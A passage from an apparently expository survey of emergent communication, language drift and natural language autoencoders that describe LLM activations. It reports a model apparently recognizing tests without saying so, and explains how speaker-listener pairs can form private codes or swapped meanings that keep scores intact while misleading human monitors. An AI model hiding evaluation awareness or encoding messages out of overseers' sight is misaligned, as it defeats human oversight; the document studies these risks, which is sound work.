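If A and B never meet, only C connects them. A and B must speak the code that C listens with, and C must speak the code that A and B listen with, but these two codes can differ. If they do, A and B lose every round when they play each other. The group then loses in two of the six speaker-listener pairings and wins two thirds of its rounds. If half the runs have matching codes and half don't, the average win rate should be about 83%. Kondylidis and colleagues' agents won 84.5% of rounds shortly after the change and 85.5% after 10,000 more rounds, so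 they barely repaired the mismatch.

Four agents had the same problem when they were split into two pairs and each at first played only with members of the other pair, so the number of agents alone doesn't determine whether they share meanings. Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared meanings require at least three agents who all interact with one another. The argument above suggests a slightly weaker condition, because five agents in a ring, each playing only with its two neighbors, would also need a single code to win every round, whereas four agents in a ring could keep two codes. For two agents who need a shared code, the researchers suggest training with a third and removing it afterwards.

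Agents can also avoid the problem by copying their partner's words, as Toquebiau and colleagues' networks do, but copying requires knowing what the speaker was referring to.

### Starting from English

A pretrained language model already shares a language with people. But the rewards in a cooperative game depend only on whether the speaker and listener understand each other, not on whether they keep speaking English. If both swap the words "red" and "blue", they win as often as before. Researchers call this kind of change language drift. It can affect the meanings of words, the grammar or both.

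*On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) studies how to combine examples of a human language with play for reward. With ten objects and ten words, there are 3,628,800 codes that always win. Examples that fix the meaning of four words leave 720. Play alone can't find which of these matches the human language, but it can rule out codes that use one word for two objects.

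In a game with ten objects, agents that learned some words from examples before playing made sensible guesses about words they had no examples for. Agents that played first invented their own code, and the examples they saw later corrected only the words those examples covered. The researchers conclude that it is better to learn from all the examples before playing than to invent a language and translate it into English afterwards.

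However, training on examples didn't make the agents interchangeable. The researchers trained 50 agents on the same 10,000 examples from an image game, with different random starting weights. When these agents played with one another, their success varied, and they did slightly better with the partner they had trained with.

One remedy is to freeze one of the agents. A frozen listener can't adapt to the speaker's new uses of words, so a speaker that swaps "red" and "blue" starts to lose. But the speaker can still learn odd wordings that happen to work with that listener.

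### A language model rewarded for being understood

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) tests whether rewarding a model for being understood can teach it better language, much as children learn partly from whether others understand them. The speaker, a small model called T5, reads a passage and writes a summary. A frozen listener reads only the summary and answers a question about the passage. The speaker's reward is the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

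The researchers first checked whether the reward could teach grammar. Deleting more of the passage or scrambling more of its words made the listener's answers worse, but removing only common words such as "the" and "of" did little harm. The reward therefore gives the speaker only a weak reason to write complete sentences.

With reward alone, the listener's answers improved, but the summaries grew from about 50% of the passage's length to more than 70% and became more like the original text. A speaker could copy the whole passage, which would convey everything without requiring any understanding, but no speaker in the main experiment did so.

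The researchers then charged the speaker for length. For a summary s of passage c, its score was

(1 − λ) · (answer score) − λ · (length of s / length of c)

If a summary grows by a tenth of the passage's length, the answer score must rise by 0.011 to offset the length penalty when λ = 0.1, and by 0.1 when λ = 0.5. When λ was 0.5 or higher, the listener's answers became worse than before training. As λ rose, the summaries turned into strings of content words, like telegrams.

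A penalty based on surprisal, which measures how unexpected the text is to the listener, had a milder effect. Dropping "the" shortens a sentence but makes the remaining words less expected, so the speaker gains little. Summaries under this penalty kept most of their original style, and answers got worse only at λ = 0.9 and above.

Neither penalty improved the speaker's grammar, and neither did reward alone. This is weak evidence against the method, because training lasted only 240 steps and the speaker was already near chance on one of the two grammar tests beforehand. In four runs that started from an untrained model, the reward never rose, even with ordinary language training in between, and the speaker ended up writing nonsense.

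### Short messages that people understand

A penalty for long messages can work much better if the speaker and listener share a history. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained speakers based on Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that reads text and images. Each game uses four images and lasts 20 rounds, so every image is the target five times. Both players see the messages and guesses from earlier rounds. Like the language models with notebooks, these speakers adapt to their partner without changing their weights, but they start from English instead of meaningless letters.

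During training, the speaker writes four descriptions of the same target, and a listener model guesses from each one. The researchers then teach the speaker to prefer some descriptions over others. Suppose the descriptions have 12, 9, 7 and 4 words, and the listener guesses wrong only on the shortest. The table shows which descriptions the speaker learns to prefer and what happened in games with photographs:

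| Training goal | Preferred descriptions | Result with new listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Success and low cost | 7 words over each of the others | Messages up to 41% shorter by the end of a game, success up by about 15% |
| Success only | 12, 9 and 7 words over 4 | High success, but much longer messages, which grew by 7% during a game |
| Low cost only | The shorter of any two | Success near chance |

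The new listeners were people, except in the last row, where another language model played the listener. With abstract shapes instead of photographs, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Near the end of a game, people responded faster to the speaker trained on both goals than to the one trained on success alone.

The speakers shortened their messages by reusing words from earlier rounds and dropping details that were no longer needed. In one game, a speaker first described a shape as having a "triangle tail" and later left that out without confusing the listener. The speakers also dropped many function words, as Stöpler and colleagues' speakers did, but here people could fill the gaps because they remembered the longer version.

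The training rules also differ. Stöpler and colleagues combine success and length in one score, so a short summary can score higher than a more successful one. Vaduguru and colleagues never prefer a description that failed over one that succeeded, and they consider length only after that. They did this partly to avoid searching for the right weights for success and length.

These speakers can see which image the listener chose, so they get more than the outcome. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) goes further and rewards the speaker according to where the listener looks while searching for the object, as estimated by a model trained on human eye movements. The paper reports that speakers trained this way produced much better descriptions than speakers that learned from the outcome alone.

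### Paying to depart from the original model

When the listener is also learning, researchers usually limit drift by penalizing the speaker for moving away from the original model. Let π₀(m) be the probability that the original model would write message m for a given target, and π(m) the trained speaker's probability. The speaker then maximizes

E[R] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

Here R is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and D is the KL divergence, which Vital and colleagues also used in their penalty. Their penalty used a copy of the speaker that slowly followed the speaker as it changed. The original model used here never changes, so the speaker can't drift away from it in many small steps.

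At the best π, moving a little probability from one message to another must not help, so R(m) − β log(π(m)/π₀(m)) has to be the same for every message. This gives

π(m) ∝ π₀(m) · exp(R(m)/β)

If two messages earn the same reward, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the original model. The penalty therefore settles the choice between equally good codes in favor of English. But it doesn't prevent drift if an odd wording wins more often. Suppose ordinary wording wins 80% of rounds, and an odd wording that the original model uses 0.1% of the time always wins:

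| Penalty strength β | Probability of the odd wording after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% |
| 0.05 | 5.2% |
| 0.02 | 96% |

The strength of the penalty determines whether the speaker keeps its wording or changes it to suit its partner. The penalty also doesn't depend directly on whether a message is true. If the original model would write "four" 60% of the time and "five" 30% of the time, the penalty for always writing "five" is only 1.2β, even if the right number is four.

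### Text written for another network

A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models trained together to describe activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it reads. One model writes an English description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. This is a Lewis game in which the activation is the target and the description is the message. The speaker learns from how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, while the listener learns from the original itself.

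People also want to read these descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used them to inspect Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes recognized it was being tested without mentioning this in its output.

The reward doesn't require descriptions that people can read. In early experiments where both models started as plain copies of the model under study, some runs ended in garbled text even though the rebuilt activations became more accurate. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, and added a penalty like the one above. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the penalty as a trade-off between the reward and staying close to the speaker's writing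 style after this first stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues haven't seen readable text turn into a hidden code since, but they think it would probably happen with enough training.

The text can also stay fluent while its meaning changes. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the accuracy of the rebuilt activations can't rule this out. Let S be the speaker, L the listener, and σ any rule that replaces each text with a different one without merging any two. If the speaker applies σ to its descriptions and the listener undoes it before reading, the result is

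(L ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ S) = L ∘ S

so the rebuilt activation is exactly the same. If σ swaps "red" and "blue", the score doesn't change, but a person now reads "blue" for everything red. Nor would the split between information loss and co-adaptation loss show the swap, because the messages are as informative as before and the listener reads them as well as before.

### Right conversation, wrong details

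Denamganaï then measured how much a reader can learn from the descriptions, using autoencoders for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B (tested on 96 real conversations) and Gemma-3-12B (tested on 93). For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, such as what the user had asked for, and then made false versions of each by changing one or two claims. A judge, also a language model, read the description and tried to pick the true account from a list with up to eight false ones.

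The score is the share of false accounts that the judge ranks below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5. Some edited accounts look suspicious even without evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with a description of a different conversation to correct for this. For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one. The right description therefore closed (0.615 − 0.563)/(1 − 0.563), or 12%, of the gap between the wrong-description score and a perfect score. For Gemma it closed about 26%. A judge that read the conversation itself closed almost all of the gap.

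When the false accounts came from other conversations instead, the judge scored 0.857 for Qwen. The descriptions thus convey what a conversation is about but little about which details are true. This may be because the training reward compares the rebuilt activation only with the original, so the speaker doesn't have to rule out a similar but false account.

A private code between speaker and listener could also cause the failure. To test this, Denamganaï ranked the accounts using each autoencoder's own listener and the other's. Qwen's descriptions worked equally well with either listener. With Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own listener closed 12 percentage points more of the distance than Qwen's did, which suggests the Gemma pair shares some conventions. But this advantage reversed when the true accounts were reworded, which Denamganaï can't explain. Since both autoencoders fail on details,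 private conventions can't be the main reason.

The descriptions leave out some information that is in the activations. In another test, the models answered multiple-choice questions after a hint that pointed to one option. Denamganaï asked the same questions without the hint to see whether it had changed the answers. On one set of questions, a simple classifier could partly tell this from the activation, scoring 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma, where guessing gives 0.5. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint.

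The text a speaker is first trained on may matter more for readability than the reward. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner first trained an autoencoder's speaker on implausible descriptions. After the full training, the autoencoder explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for the standard version, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6%. The standard version's share had fallen from 21% to 7.6% during training with the reward. A penalty for leaving the starting point didn't prevent that decline, and it can't help if the starting point is bad.

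### Swapping in a listener that didn't train with the speaker

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found clearer private codes in small models trained on artificial stories, where the true content of every activation was known. The test changes one claim in a description, such as a color, and checks whether the rebuilt activation gets worse. If it does, the listener was relying on that claim. If the claim was also false, the pair may be using the word as a signal for something else.

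This happened in all five runs with standard training. Dingeto then replaced each listener with one that had never seen the speaker's descriptions, much as Kondylidis and colleagues brought in a new partner. The original listeners had relied on 53 to 89% of the claims in the places where the codes appeared, but the new ones relied on 8 to 23%. The new listeners weren't simply worse readers, because true claims still worked with them.

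In the same test on the released autoencoder for Qwen, the listener relied on only about 2% of the specific claims. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter. Paraphrasing the descriptions left the rebuilt activations accurate, but masking their content words did not, so the listener depended more on the general topic than on particular facts.

Rewarding the speaker for claims that the listener relies on didn't help. The speaker raised its score by merging and restructuring sentences, and a separate check of individual claims found no improvement. Dingeto had more success training the model under study so that a simple classifier could read chosen facts from its activations. New autoencoders trained on these activations stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. With a larger pretrained model, the classifier could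 still read the facts reliably, but the autoencoder's statements about them were true only 44 to 46% of the time.
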